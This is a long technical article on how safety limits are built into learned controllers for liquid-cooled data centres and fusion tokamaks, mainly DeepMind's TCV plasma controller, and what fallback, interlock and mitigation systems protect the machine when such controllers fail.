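Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says that the company has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. This is one of the widest known deployments of learned cooling control, although the only savings Meta reports are still from the pilot. The article also says that most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, but it doesn't say that the controller runs there.

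### When the coolant stops

In liquid-cooled halls, pumps push coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. This removes far more heat than air can, but leaves much less time to respond when it fails. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, collected the known figures in *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research with a December 2025 deadline. The time constant of air-cooled servers, roughly the time they take to complete two-thirds of a temperature change, is 5 to 10 minutes. Liquid-cooled servers at full load start to throttle, slowing their chips to produce less heat, about 30 seconds after the flow stops.

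The 30-second figure is probably too generous for current hardware. It comes from processors of up to 160 watts, according to ASHRAE Journal's *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers, Part 2*, a podcast from June 2025 in which one engineer put current processors at up to 750 watts. If a chip and its plate store heat C for each degree of warming, and the chip may warm by ΔT before it throttles, the time available at power P is about

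t = C × ΔT / P

With the same C and ΔT, the time at 750 watts would be about six seconds (30 × 160/750). This is only a rough guide, because newer chips differ in both quantities. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says a high-power chip can reach its thermal limit in under a second. Vertiv sells backup power and so has a reason to quote the worst case, but Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) also gives the time in seconds.

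A power cut can stop the flow. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* explains that the heat-rejection plant stops at once, while the servers keep running on batteries and producing heat. ASHRAE says that data centres typically don't put chillers and pumps on battery backup, because air-cooled rooms could last at least a minute without them.

A controller with a five-minute cycle is too slow to help in an emergency. If a pump fails at a random moment and the chips will overheat in 30 seconds, there is a 10 per cent chance that the next command arrives in time. With six seconds, the chance is 2 per cent. Even if the command arrives in time, a controller that averages its last five outputs would make only a fifth of the intended change. Monitoring that switches to a fallback controller only after a violation has the same problem, and an operator has almost no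 chance to step in.

Faster and simpler equipment has to do this work. Spare pumps take over, and the chips slow down or switch themselves off. That protects the processors, though Vertiv warns that memory and power regulators may lack the same protection. Davis (2025) points out in *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow* that AI training can continue from a saved checkpoint after individual machines fail, so the loss is often tolerable. For services that can't stop, ASHRAE advises being able to move the work elsewhere before the first server throttles, according to DCD's *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. An operator quoted in DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* concentrates on keeping the liquid moving, with spare pumping units and a second loop. The leak responses NVIDIA (2026) describes are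 also fixed in advance. Its software stops workloads and isolates machines according to where the leak is and how many devices it affects.

A slow learned controller can still choose coolant temperatures and flow rates in normal operation, but those choices affect how long the servers can run before they throttle if cooling fails. Suppose a chip normally runs 20 degrees below the point where it throttles and warms by 2 degrees a second when the flow stops. It would throttle after ten seconds. If the controller saves energy by supplying coolant that is 5 degrees warmer, the chip would throttle after seven and a half seconds. Every temperature limit still holds, and no sensor shows the lost time. The operators would need to set a minimum time to throttling, or a cap on coolant temperature derived from that minimum.

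Learning is also harder with AI chips, whose power peaks rise in under a millisecond. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that these peaks can be too fast for the monitoring equipment to record, and logs with one reading every five minutes will not contain them. Random exploration is also less safe. On Google's floor, small steps gave the sensors time to show a problem before a fan had moved much further. After a change in coolant flow, the chips may reach their new temperature before the next 30-second step, so the lower limit on the flow has to be safe without relying on small steps. Choosing that limit, or building a simulator to train in, requires measurements of how fast current chips heat up when the flow drops. ASHRAE found no published data on how fast the coolant may safely warm in such failures. The tests it has requested, on chips of up to 1,000 watts, were to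 start in April 2026 at the earliest.

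## How were limits built into the TCV plasma controller?

A safety system has less than a millisecond to act on an elongated plasma in TCV, compared with seconds in a liquid-cooled hall. DeepMind and EPFL's learned controller for TCV sends new voltages every tenth of a millisecond, so it could not search through 100,000 candidate commands as BCOOLER did. Instead, Degrave and colleagues built the limits into the controller's training and relied on the trained network to stay within them.

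### One network for 19 coils

With a conventional magnetic controller, engineers first calculate the coil currents that should produce the plasma they want. During the experiment, separate PID loops correct the plasma's current and position, while another program estimates its shape from the magnetic measurements and adjusts the coils. The loops must not interfere with one another, and each new plasma shape requires a lot of new design work.

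Degrave and colleagues replaced these parts with one neural network. It receives 92 measurements: 34 of magnetic flux from wire loops, 38 of the local magnetic field from probes, 19 of the currents in the coils, and one of the difference in current between the two ohmic circuits, which drive the plasma current. It also receives the targets for that moment, including the plasma current and 32 points on the desired boundary. The network turns these inputs into 19 voltages without a separate step that works out the plasma's shape.

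Training used two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy that chooses the voltages. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from choosing particular voltages in a given situation, and the training algorithm adjusts the actor towards voltages with higher estimated reward. Only the actor runs on TCV, so only it has to be fast. It has about 266,000 adjustable numbers and no memory of earlier measurements.

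The critic has about 718,000 parameters and a memory. The memory helps because one set of measurements doesn't show how the plasma is moving or which earlier commands are still taking effect. Training with a critic that had no memory produced notably worse policies, even when that critic had 3.4 million parameters.

The critic is the part of this system most like BCOOLER's forecasting networks, because it learns to give low values to situations that tend to end badly. But BCOOLER's networks could rule out a command during operation, whereas on TCV no other network checks the actor's commands before they are sent.

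### Scoring the simulated plasma

During training, software scored the simulated plasma after every command. *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) lists the quantities that could enter the score. Many describe the plasma, such as the distance between its boundary and the target points. Others describe the equipment, such as the currents in the shaping coils, the difference between the ohmic currents, and any requested voltage outside the allowed range. The software converted each error into a score between 0 and 1.

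Tracey and colleagues give the formula for one common conversion, which simplifies to

score = min(1, 2/(1 + 19^k)), with k = (error − good)/(bad − good)

The designer chooses two values for each quantity. An error at or below "good" earns the full score of 1, and an error equal to "bad" earns 0.1. (The formula as printed in the paper appears to have the two ends reversed. The version here follows the accompanying explanation.)

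The software then combines the scores into a single reward:

reward = Σ wᵢ xᵢ e^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ e^(αxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a score and wᵢ is the importance the designer gives it. If α is zero, the reward is an ordinary weighted average of the scores. If α is well below zero, the lowest scores get most of the weight, so the reward is close to the lowest score.

Suppose a plasma has three equally important scored quantities, and α is −5. The good and bad values for shape are ones Tracey and colleagues used, and the other numbers are invented.

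| Quantity | Good | Bad | Error now | Score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary shape | 0.5 cm | 5 cm | 2 cm | 0.55 | 76% |
| Plasma current | 1 kA | 11 kA | 2 kA | 0.85 | 16% |
| Difference between ohmic currents | 0.2 kA | 2 kA | 0.1 kA | 1.00 | 8% |

The plain average of the scores is 0.80, but the reward is 0.63 because the low shape score carries the most weight. Halving the shape error to 1 cm would raise the reward to 0.87. Raising the plasma current score to perfect would slightly lower the reward, to 0.62, because weight would shift from the current score to the shape score. The policy therefore gains most by improving its lowest score.

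This is useful when one of the scores is for a coil current. With a plain average, a very accurate shape could make up for a dangerously high current. Here, the low score for the current would pull down the whole reward, and a better shape could do little to offset it. A policy could still trade one for the other, though, because a bad score only reduces the reward.

Designing the reward took trial and error. Felici says the team eventually found one reward function that worked for most cases. In slides from November 2023, Degrave and colleagues say they needed several iterations of the reward to achieve stability. The slides show a shot labelled 0.024 seconds beside a later one of 0.55 seconds, which suggests that at least one early policy lost the plasma almost immediately.

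### Ending a run

The team used termination conditions for limits that the policy should never cross. Crossing one ended the simulated run with a large penalty. These conditions covered the maximum coil current and the edge safety factor. The safety factor is the number of times a magnetic field line goes round the tokamak the long way for each time it goes round the short way. If it falls too low at the plasma's edge, the plasma becomes unstable and may disrupt.

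Felici adds two other examples, a plasma too far from its target and a simulator that fails to find a solution. The simulator took five small time steps for each command, and the software checked the conditions at each step, so a policy that crossed a limit and came back between two commands was still penalised.

The choice of thresholds depends on the machine. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, describe a similar controller for EAST, a larger tokamak in China, which they have run only in simulation. Their conditions include these:

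| Quantity | The simulated EAST run ends if |
|---|---|
| Plasma current | it falls below 20 kA, or is more than 50 kA from its target |
| Edge safety factor | it falls below 2.0 |
| Plasma's half-width | it falls below 0.2 m |
| Boundary points | they are more than 0.2 m from their targets |
| Spread of currents in the central coils | it grows by more than 9.5 kA |

Some of these thresholds mark physical or engineering limits, while others end runs that have gone too far off course to be worth simulating. In the three runs that Adishchev and colleagues show in detail, the edge safety factor stayed above 5, far from its threshold.

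A penalty for crossing a limit mostly affects what the policy does just before the crossing. For TCV, Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-millisecond step, so a reward or penalty 10 milliseconds away counts for 37 per cent of its full value, and one 100 milliseconds away for about 0.004 per cent.

The reward for perfect control was 100 points per second, or 0.01 per step. After discounting, all future reward from perfect control is worth about 1 point. Suppose the penalty for a termination is 10 points (an invented figure). Ten milliseconds before the plasma crosses a limit, the discounted penalty is 3.7 points, more than the policy could earn from perfect control. A hundred milliseconds before, it is 0.0004 points, about 4% of the reward for a single step.

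That short horizon suits vertical instability, which can destroy the plasma within a few milliseconds. It is less suitable for coil currents, which can creep towards their maximum over hundreds of milliseconds. By the time the penalty is near enough to affect the policy's actions, the policy may no longer be able to hold the plasma without that current. Scoring the coil currents at every step probably helped, since it can reduce the reward long before a current reaches its limit.

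### Regions the simulator gets wrong

The simulator, FGE, calculates how the coils, the vessel and the plasma affect one another's currents and fields. It does not model how heat moves through the plasma, and it describes the plasma's internal profiles with simple curves. Degrave and colleagues found these curves accurate enough for most purposes, but they knew of some regions where the simulated plasma behaved unlike a real one.

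The TCV team used rewards and termination conditions to keep the policy out of regions where the simulator was unreliable, a technique they call learned-region avoidance. They had to know beforehand where those regions were, so the technique offers no protection against simulator errors that nobody has noticed. BCOOLER's filter, by contrast, automatically measured how much its networks disagreed about each candidate action.

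The team also used it to deal with a hardware fault. When the current in a coil changes direction and the controller requests too low a voltage, the power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for some time. The simulated power supplies had only a delay and some offsets, so they presumably never got stuck, and a policy trained on them would not have learned to avoid the fault.

The engineers therefore designed the reward to discourage currents near zero. A coil sometimes has to reverse its current, so the policy could not always avoid zero. It learned to raise the voltage at the reversal, which carried the current through zero quickly and kept the real power supplies from sticking. The engineers had to know about the fault to do this, but they did not have to model it accurately.

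### Varying the plasma, the delays and the noise

A policy trained on one simulated plasma might fail on a slightly different real one. Three important properties are hard to know in advance: the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure relative to the magnetic pressure, and how strongly its current concentrates in the centre. Degrave and colleagues drew new values for all three at the start of each simulated run, from ranges based on earlier TCV experiments. They used a logarithmic scale, which makes a value between 1 and 2 as likely as one between 2 and 4.

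The policy never received these values, because TCV can't measure them directly, so it had to find voltages that worked across the whole range. This gives some protection against uncertainty, but only inside the range. It can also reduce accuracy, since the best voltages for one resistance may be slightly wrong for another.

The training software also imitated the sensors and power supplies. It delayed the sensor readings and added random noise, using values measured on TCV while the plasma was steady. The simulated power supplies had a fixed delay, a fixed offset, and another offset that changed from run to run. The plasma keeps moving while a command is on its way, so a policy trained without delays would tend to correct too late. In the most elongated experiment, an uncorrected drift would have grown by about 15 per cent in a single control step.

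In each simulated run, the plasma's properties stayed constant, but they can change during a real discharge. One experiment on TCV tested the controller under such a change. Beams of fast particles heated the plasma until it entered H-mode, a state in which it holds its energy better, and its pressure rose considerably. The controller controlled the plasma's current and position accurately throughout, so it could cope with at least this change.

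Other groups have tried to make the simulated plasma more realistic. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the first such controller on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Its simulator also models how conditions inside the plasma evolve, which appeared to be essential for good control. For the Chinese tokamak HL-3, *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes training a controller in a simulator learned entirely from data. Such a simulator needs data from suitable experiments, and Degrave and colleagues point out that there may be hardly any for new plasma shapes.

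### What remains of the limits on the real machine

When the controller runs on TCV, no software computes rewards or checks termination conditions, so the limits affect its actions only through what the network learned in training. The network's measurements include the coil currents, and if it acts to restrain one that is rising, it does so because training favoured policies that did.

Even the limits on voltage commands seem to have entered partly through the reward, since Felici's list includes a penalty for voltages outside the allowed range. Adishchev and colleagues instead built the electrical limits of the EAST coils into the range of commands their policy can give. The policy can command only changes in current that the power supplies can deliver, and no coil can exceed its rated 12.5 kiloamperes. A badly trained policy could still lose control of the simulated plasma, but it could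 not break either limit.

Experiments on TCV have since shown that a program can also handle coil-current limits during a discharge. *Implementation of an ITER-relevant QP-based Current Limit Avoidance algorithm* (2025) reports tests in which the control system repeatedly solved a small optimisation problem with the current limits as explicit constraints. Unlike learned behaviour, these constraints don't depend on whether the situation resembles the training. The work is meant for large machines such as ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, where a coil that reaches its limit could lead to a major disruption.

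Tracey and colleagues measured in simulation how quickly a policy's performance drops as its task changes. They trained the policy on one sequence of plasma shapes, then moved the target position or changed the target current without retraining it. The maximum total reward was 100.

| Change in the target | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 98.5 |
| Plasma 2 cm lower | 97.3 |
| Plasma 10 cm lower | 84.7 |
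| Plasma 20 cm lower | 33.5 |
| Current 10 kA higher | 94.7 |
| Current 20 kA higher | 89.9 |
| Current 50 kA lower | 76.7 |

These totals mostly measure how well the policy followed its targets, not how often it would have broken a limit. But the same network weights produce both the tracking and the avoidance of limits, so there is little reason to expect the avoidance to last longer than the tracking.

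Engineers can at least use simulations to find out where a policy works before they use it. Adishchev and colleagues ran theirs once on each of 1,024 simulated targets. The policy had to form a plasma that no longer rested against the wall and keep it off the wall. With target currents below 300 kiloamperes, the plasma was still off the wall at the end of about 73 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for higher currents. They think many of the failed targets were not achievable, but an operator would know to avoid the failed targets whatever the cause. However, the results are only reliable if the simulator is accurate.

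### Running the network in 50 microseconds

During training, the actor outputs an average and a spread for each voltage, and the software picks a random value around the average, which helps the policy discover better commands. On TCV, the software always sends the average and the weights no longer change, so the same measurements and targets always produce the same voltages. This makes the controller easier to test than BCOOLER, which retrained every day and sometimes explored, because the network that the engineers examine before a shot is the one that will run.

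Each control cycle lasts 100 microseconds. Signal processing and logging take half of that, which leaves 50 microseconds for the network. The engineers made the network small enough to fit in the processor's fast memory and removed calculations used only in training. They compiled it together with its table of targets and ran extensive automatic timing tests on every compiled policy before using it.

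The time limit is easier to verify by testing than the limits on current or the safety factor. The network does the same arithmetic on every cycle, whatever the plasma is doing, so tests on the control computer are good evidence of how long it will take during a shot. Whether it stays within a coil limit depends on the state of the plasma, and no set of tests can cover every state.

### What happened on TCV

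The first demonstration covered most of what a controller has to do in a discharge. The policy took over a plasma, raised its current to 150 kiloamperes, stretched it, and moved it vertically by 10 cm. It then formed an X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. A plasma bounded by an X-point is called diverted, because the field lines there lead escaping particles to a chosen part of the wall. Finally, the policy returned the plasma to a simple shape and reduced its current. Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm reasonable for this test.

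The other demonstrations produced shapes that physicists want to study. One was similar to the shape proposed for ITER. Another had strongly negative triangularity, so its cross-section looked roughly like a backwards D. The snowflake shape has two X-points close together to spread the exhaust over a larger area. The errors below are root-mean-square values, which count large errors more heavily than a simple average.

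| Experiment | Error in plasma current | Error in boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like shape, with heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

All five are within the tolerances of the first test. The smallest boundary errors should be read with some caution, because the exact boundary can't be seen and the team had to reconstruct it afterwards from magnetic measurements. This method typically agrees with camera images to about 1 cm. When the team ran the ITER-like experiment without heating, the same controller performed much as it had in the heated run before the heating began, so the team reproduced that result at least once.

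The results show that policies trained only in simulation can control a real plasma without further adjustment. They are weaker evidence about the limits, because an accurate plasma shape doesn't show how close the coil currents came to their maximums, and a few successful demonstrations can't establish how often a policy would fail. Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions.

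The most unusual experiment kept two separate plasmas, called droplets, in the vessel at the same time. The policy earned reward for holding each droplet in place while increasing its current, whatever its shape. It did this for the full 200 milliseconds planned. The simulation was simpler than in the other experiments because it treated the droplets as having no pressure. The engineers also disconnected the fast coil inside the vessel.

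When the team trained a policy to maintain only the plasma's position and current, leaving its shape unspecified, the policy made the plasma rounder. A plasma with low elongation has no vertical instability, so this removed the main danger even though the goal didn't require it. The policy probably learned to do this because a stable plasma made it easier to keep earning rewards and avoid the termination penalty.

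Here the policy's own solution was safer than one the designers might have specified, but it would have been a failure if they had wanted an elongated plasma and not specified one. In the EAST simulations, the result was less convenient. The policy received a large bonus for forming a diverted plasma, and around that moment it stretched the plasma well beyond its target. Adishchev and colleagues think this made the change smoother and the plasma more stable. They may be right, but the operator would still get a shape that nobody had requested.

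### Tighter rewards, and a lost plasma

Tracey and colleagues wanted to make the method practical for routine use by improving its accuracy and speeding up its training. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on TCV with a newer neural-network method, but still lists routine operation as future work. Google DeepMind (2025) has begun studying how learned controllers could spread the heat from the plasma in Commonwealth Fusion Systems' SPARC tokamak.

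The simplest change was to demand more precision. For a plasma that only had to keep its shape, the researchers moved the "good" error from 0.5 cm to zero and the "bad" one from 5 to 2.5 cm, which cut the average shape error in simulation by 65 per cent. For the snowflake, applying the same tightening to the X-points from the start made training fail, because the policy rarely reached the right shape by chance and the strict score gave it almost no reward for getting closer. Training with the lenient score first and then tightening it worked better, reducing the X-point error by 57 per cent.

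A second change dealt with small, persistent errors. A PID controller removes these by adding up past errors, but the TCV network has no memory. Tracey and colleagues therefore calculated the average error in plasma current since the start of the run and gave it to the network as an extra input. In simulation, this greatly reduced the persistent error in the current but made the plasma shape slightly less accurate. They did not give the network a memory because they thought that would make it more likely to learn peculiarities of the simulator.

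To speed up training, the researchers split a long discharge into chunks that the policy could practise separately. Simulating a one-second discharge took about five hours, and the policy had to get through the early stages every time before it could practise the later ones. With three chunks, the policy reached a reward of 96 out of 100 in about 10 hours instead of 40.

Training on chunks of a discharge could have weakened the limits on the coils. Each chunk starts with freshly calculated coil currents, so a policy might learn to raise the currents aggressively because the chunk would end before they reached their maximums. To counter this risk, Tracey and colleagues had some of the simulators run the whole discharge, where this behaviour would be penalised. They found no sign of the problem in simulation, and a discharge on TCV with a policy trained this way also went as expected.

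The tighter rewards did less well on the machine. In the test of keeping a steady shape, the policy with the best result in simulation was not the best on TCV:

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training, ordinary reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training, tighter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

With the ordinary reward, the error on TCV was twice the error in simulation, and with the tighter reward it was almost five times as large. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise policy may have been less robust to this. The error grew during the discharge, which fits that explanation. But each policy was tested in only one discharge, and the difference between the last two is less than 2 millimetres, so the result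 could also be due to chance.

The snowflake test ended more seriously, with the plasma disrupting about 0.58 seconds after the policy with the tighter reward took over. The policy first formed two X-points 34 cm apart and brought them to within 6.7 cm of each other, about as close as in 2022. Its X-point error was 1.74 cm, less than half the earlier 3.66 cm. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically, and its boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points before the disruption.

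The policy's error of 1.74 cm, compared with 0.27 cm in simulation, covers only the time before the policy lost control of the plasma. By that measure it still improved on its predecessor, so a policy can follow its targets more accurately and still lose control. One discharge isn't enough to tell whether the tighter reward caused the disruption, since two X-points so close together are hard to control in any case.

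## What protects a tokamak if the learned controller fails?

In 2023, a learned controller operating every magnet coil on TCV lost a snowflake plasma. TCV could withstand this because it is a small research tokamak with short discharges, and its physicists sometimes steer a plasma towards a disruption on purpose. On a much larger tokamak, the same failure could melt parts of the wall, so something other than the learned controller has to limit the damage.

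### Before and after the handover

In the first demonstration by Degrave and colleagues, the network took over from TCV's conventional controller 87.2 milliseconds into the discharge and first had to steady the plasma current at 110 kiloamperes.

Because the handover time was fixed in advance, the engineers could start the simulated training runs from a plasma that an earlier experiment had produced at that moment. But a fixed time doesn't ensure that the plasma is in its usual condition at handover, and Degrave and colleagues describe no check for this. They also describe no rule for returning control if the network controlled the plasma poorly. In the first demonstration, the network kept control even while the plasma current was being lowered at the end.

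The network also combined control tasks that TCV normally keeps separate. *Kinetic Equilibrium Prediction at TCV using RAPTOR and FBT* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which two combinations of external coils control the plasma's vertical and radial position and a coil inside the vessel keeps it vertically stable. The vertical stabiliser can then still work if the shape control fails, but when one network drives all the coils, a single bad output can disturb the plasma's shape, current and vertical stability together.

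### Five milliseconds

In the most elongated TCV plasma, the vertical instability grew at about 1,400 per second. A small displacement z₀ that nobody corrects becomes

z(t) = z₀ e^(1400t)

after t seconds. It grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 0.7 milliseconds, or roughly every seven control steps. Suppose the plasma starts a tenth of a millimetre from where it should be.

| Time without correction | Control steps | Displacement |
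|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 mm |
| 1 ms | 10 | 0.4 mm |
| 2 ms | 20 | 1.6 mm |
| 3 ms | 30 | 6.7 mm |
| 4 ms | 40 | 2.7 cm |
| 5 ms | 50 | 11 cm |

According to the formula, the plasma's displacement grows roughly a thousandfold in five milliseconds, so an initial error of 1 millimetre would grow to more than a metre in a vessel 1.5 metres high. The formula only holds for small displacements, and the plasma hits the wall soon after they stop being small.

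An operator override like the one Google used in its data centres would be useless in a tokamak, because a person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal. Even in the first demonstration, where the plasma was less unstable and its instability grew at 150 per second, an uncorrected drift would have grown a thousandfold in 46 milliseconds.

An automatic fallback might work, but it would have little time to act. Suppose it can recover a plasma up to 2 centimetres out of place, and detecting the fault and switching over takes one millisecond. The displacement grows fourfold in that time, so the switch has to begin before it reaches 5 millimetres. If switching takes two milliseconds, the threshold falls to 1.2 millimetres. (The recovery limit and switching times are invented.) The boundary of this plasma was typically 1.6 centimetres from its target even under good control, so a trigger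 based on shape error alone would go off constantly. A usable trigger would probably have to respond to the plasma's speed.

The fallback also needs a procedure for handling the plasma it receives. It would be easier to design one that gives up the shape, makes the plasma rounder and therefore more stable, and lowers its current. A conventional fallback that could hold a snowflake would require much of the design work that the network was meant to save.

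### TCV's own protections

EPFL has published a fair amount about TCV's control system but much less about its protection systems. The slides for *Overview of the TCV digital real time plasma control system* (Galperti, Felici and colleagues, July 2021) show two main computers that can run control code on the same discharge, but only one is in command. They are labelled "release" and "debug", which suggests that the second is for testing new code on live measurements. The slides describe no automatic switch between them after a fault, and no machine-protection interlock.

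*Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) describes how a supervisor handles abnormal events. The software monitors for events such as a growing instability or a heating system close to its energy limit, and assigns each a danger level from "no" to "extreme". It converts each danger level into a reaction level, and the combination of reactions determines which of five kinds of plan it chooses: normal operation, recovery, a backup plan with easier targets, a soft shutdown, or disruption mitigation.

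The system's reaction depends on the event. One type of instability only reduces the plasma's performance, so the strongest reaction to it is recovery. Another can cause a disruption, so the reaction can go as far as mitigation. Once an event has reached the level for soft shutdown or mitigation, the reaction can't go back down, so a brief improvement in a reading can't interrupt a shutdown.

Vu and colleagues tested the supervisor while slowly adding gas to a plasma. Too high a density causes a disruption, so the software continuously estimated how far the plasma was from the density limit. When the distance fell below a first threshold, the system added heating and slowed the rise in gas flow. At a second threshold, it switched to recovery, held the gas flow constant and set the heating request to maximum. A third threshold would have started a soft shutdown, but the plasma disrupted before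 reaching it.

The team wanted a slow approach to the limit for physics studies, and the supervisor produced one. The result is less encouraging as a test of protection, because the last defence depended on an estimated boundary, and either the estimate was too optimistic or the threshold was too close to the boundary. More margin would have helped, but it would also have ended some healthy discharges early.

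Nobody seems to have published which of these protections, if any, acted during the learned-control experiments. Degrave and colleagues name no protection system that intervened and don't say whether the supervisor was running. *Overview of the TCV digital real-time plasma control system*, a later paper by Galperti, Felici and colleagues (2024), lists plasma supervision and disruption avoidance among TCV's real-time software. The power supplies presumably kept whatever protection they have on any other shot.

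Coil limits are the easiest protection to separate from the controller. *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* (2026) describes software for simulating and designing tokamak discharges. The software includes a layer that limits coil currents much as Lazic and colleagues limited their fans and valves. It caps how fast each current may change and, if the user has set upper and lower limits, keeps the current between them. For example, a coil might carry 4.90 kiloamperes, with a limit of 5 kiloamperes and a maximum rise of 0.05 kiloamperes per millisecond. If the controller commands an increase of 0.20 kiloamperes, the layer allows 0.05 in the first millisecond and 0.05 in the second, then no more because the current has reached its limit.

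Clipping a request for too much current works whatever sends the request, but it protects only the coil. If the plasma needed the extra current to stay in place, clipping may cause a disruption. *Implementation of an ITER-relevant QP-based Current Limit Avoidance algorithm* therefore used experiments on TCV to look for ways to keep the currents away from their limits.

### When a disruption damages the machine

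Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that much depended on the machine. They write that a tokamak that can't tolerate certain kinds of disruption should have a protection layer during experiments, such as "a simpler fallback controller or interlock system".

Eidietis (2021), in slides for a workshop on disruptions, describes the damage each stage of a disruption can cause. The plasma first dumps its heat, much of it onto the divertor, the part of the wall built to take the exhaust, and this can erode the surface. Then the plasma current collapses, which drives currents through the vessel, and the resulting forces can permanently bend metal. The collapse can also accelerate electrons to millions of electronvolts, and a beam of them can melt wall components and cause water leaks.

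Larger tokamaks involve far more energy. In the TCV density experiment, the neutral beam, which heats the plasma with fast particles, could deliver 1.3 megajoules over the whole discharge. An ITER-scale plasma would hold a few hundred megajoules of heat at any moment. If 300 megajoules escaped in three milliseconds, the average power would be 100 gigawatts.

According to Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma. Conventional control has not been reliable enough to keep disruptions that rare. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, cite a ten-year survey of JET, a large European tokamak, where better operation cut the disruption rate from about 15 per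 cent to below 4 per cent, but a 4 per cent rate would still mean four disruptions in a hundred discharges.

Eidietis lists the defences as choosing a plasma that is stable without help, then active stability control, soft shutdown and mitigation. For mitigation, ITER is to have a system that fires shattered pellets of frozen hydrogen and neon into the plasma. The neon makes the plasma radiate its energy as light over the whole wall, so less of it lands on a few spots. Mitigation ends the discharge and still stresses the machine, so operators want to use it rarely. ITER's design also has a central interlock system separate from the plasma control system.

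An interlock can safely shut down a furnace by cutting off its gas, but switching off a tokamak's control coils can cause a disruption, because the plasma keeps its energy and loses what was holding it in place. A gentle shutdown therefore requires a working controller. If the learned controller has failed, another controller has to shut the plasma down, or the mitigation system has to fire.

### Learned controllers on other tokamaks

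Since 2022, several groups have run learned controllers on tokamaks other than TCV, and most gave the network less of the control task than it had on TCV. Seo and colleagues worked on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States, where Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) ran their magnetic controller. Xing and colleagues worked on EXL-50U, a compact, nearly spherical tokamak that the Chinese energy company ENN runs. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the same machine.

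| Account | Tokamak | What the learned controller set | What conventional control kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | DIII-D | Total beam power and one aspect of the plasma's shape | Coil currents and the individual beams |
| Subbotin and colleagues | DIII-D | 18 shaping coils | A fast vertical loop, in some tests |
| Guo and colleagues | EXL-50U | The central solenoid and ten other coils | The fast vertical loop |
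| Xing and colleagues | EXL-50U | Voltage of the fast vertical coils | The other coils |

#### Avoiding tearing on DIII-D

A tearing instability breaks and reconnects the magnetic field inside the plasma. Heat then escapes, and a disruption often follows. Higher pressure is better for fusion but usually makes tearing more likely. Seo and colleagues trained a neural network on past experiments to predict the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead, and then used it as the simulator for training a controller. The reward was

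β if T < k, and k − T otherwise

where β is a scaled measure of the predicted pressure, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing, and k is a threshold. Suppose β is 2 and k is 0.5. At T = 0.49 the controller earns 2 points, and at T = 0.51 it loses 0.01, so a little extra pressure is never worth crossing the threshold.

On the real machine, the controller adjusted only the total beam power and how far the top of the plasma leaned towards the centre of the machine. DIII-D's existing control system turned these two values into coil currents and settings for eight beams, and kept other quantities within limits the physicists had set. The network could still cause tearing by setting the two values badly, but it couldn't send an arbitrary voltage to a coil.

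The team ran the controller with the threshold k set to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The plasma survived to the planned end of its steady phase at 0.5 and 0.7, but disrupted at 0.2, the most cautious setting. The predictive model gave about 300 milliseconds' warning, and the controller tried to cut the beam power further. However, the power was already at the minimum that the operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state, and the controller's training had not included that minimum.

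This failure is a problem for anyone who adds limits to a finished controller. The minimum power was a reasonable rule, and the network's response to the danger was also reasonable, but the combination left the network with no useful action. If the simulator had enforced the same minimum, the controller might have learned to stay further above it or to rely more on the plasma's shape.

Seo and colleagues describe four discharges under the learned controller, two of which disrupted. In one of these, a separate fault made DIII-D lose control of the plasma current, so the network probably did not cause the disruption. The four discharges went better than those earlier in the session, almost all of which disrupted, but the comparison is not quite fair because in some of the earlier discharges tearing began before the learned controller was due to start.

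They also report that, in simulation, the controller lowered the likelihood of tearing in 98.6 per cent of unstable cases, drawn from 1,000 recorded plasma states. The same predictive model was used to train and score the controller, so any error in it would affect both. Its forecasts are also moderately sensitive to bad measurements, since an error of 10 per cent in the plasma's density changed the estimated likelihood by about 20 per cent.

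#### Magnetic control on DIII-D

Subbotin and colleagues' controller was closer to the one on TCV, with a network that turned magnetic measurements into commands for 18 coils every quarter of a millisecond. They tested it near the end of discharges that other scientists had finished using, so losing the plasma would waste little research time. For each coil, the network output a number between −10 and +10, which the hardware converted into a share of the available voltage.

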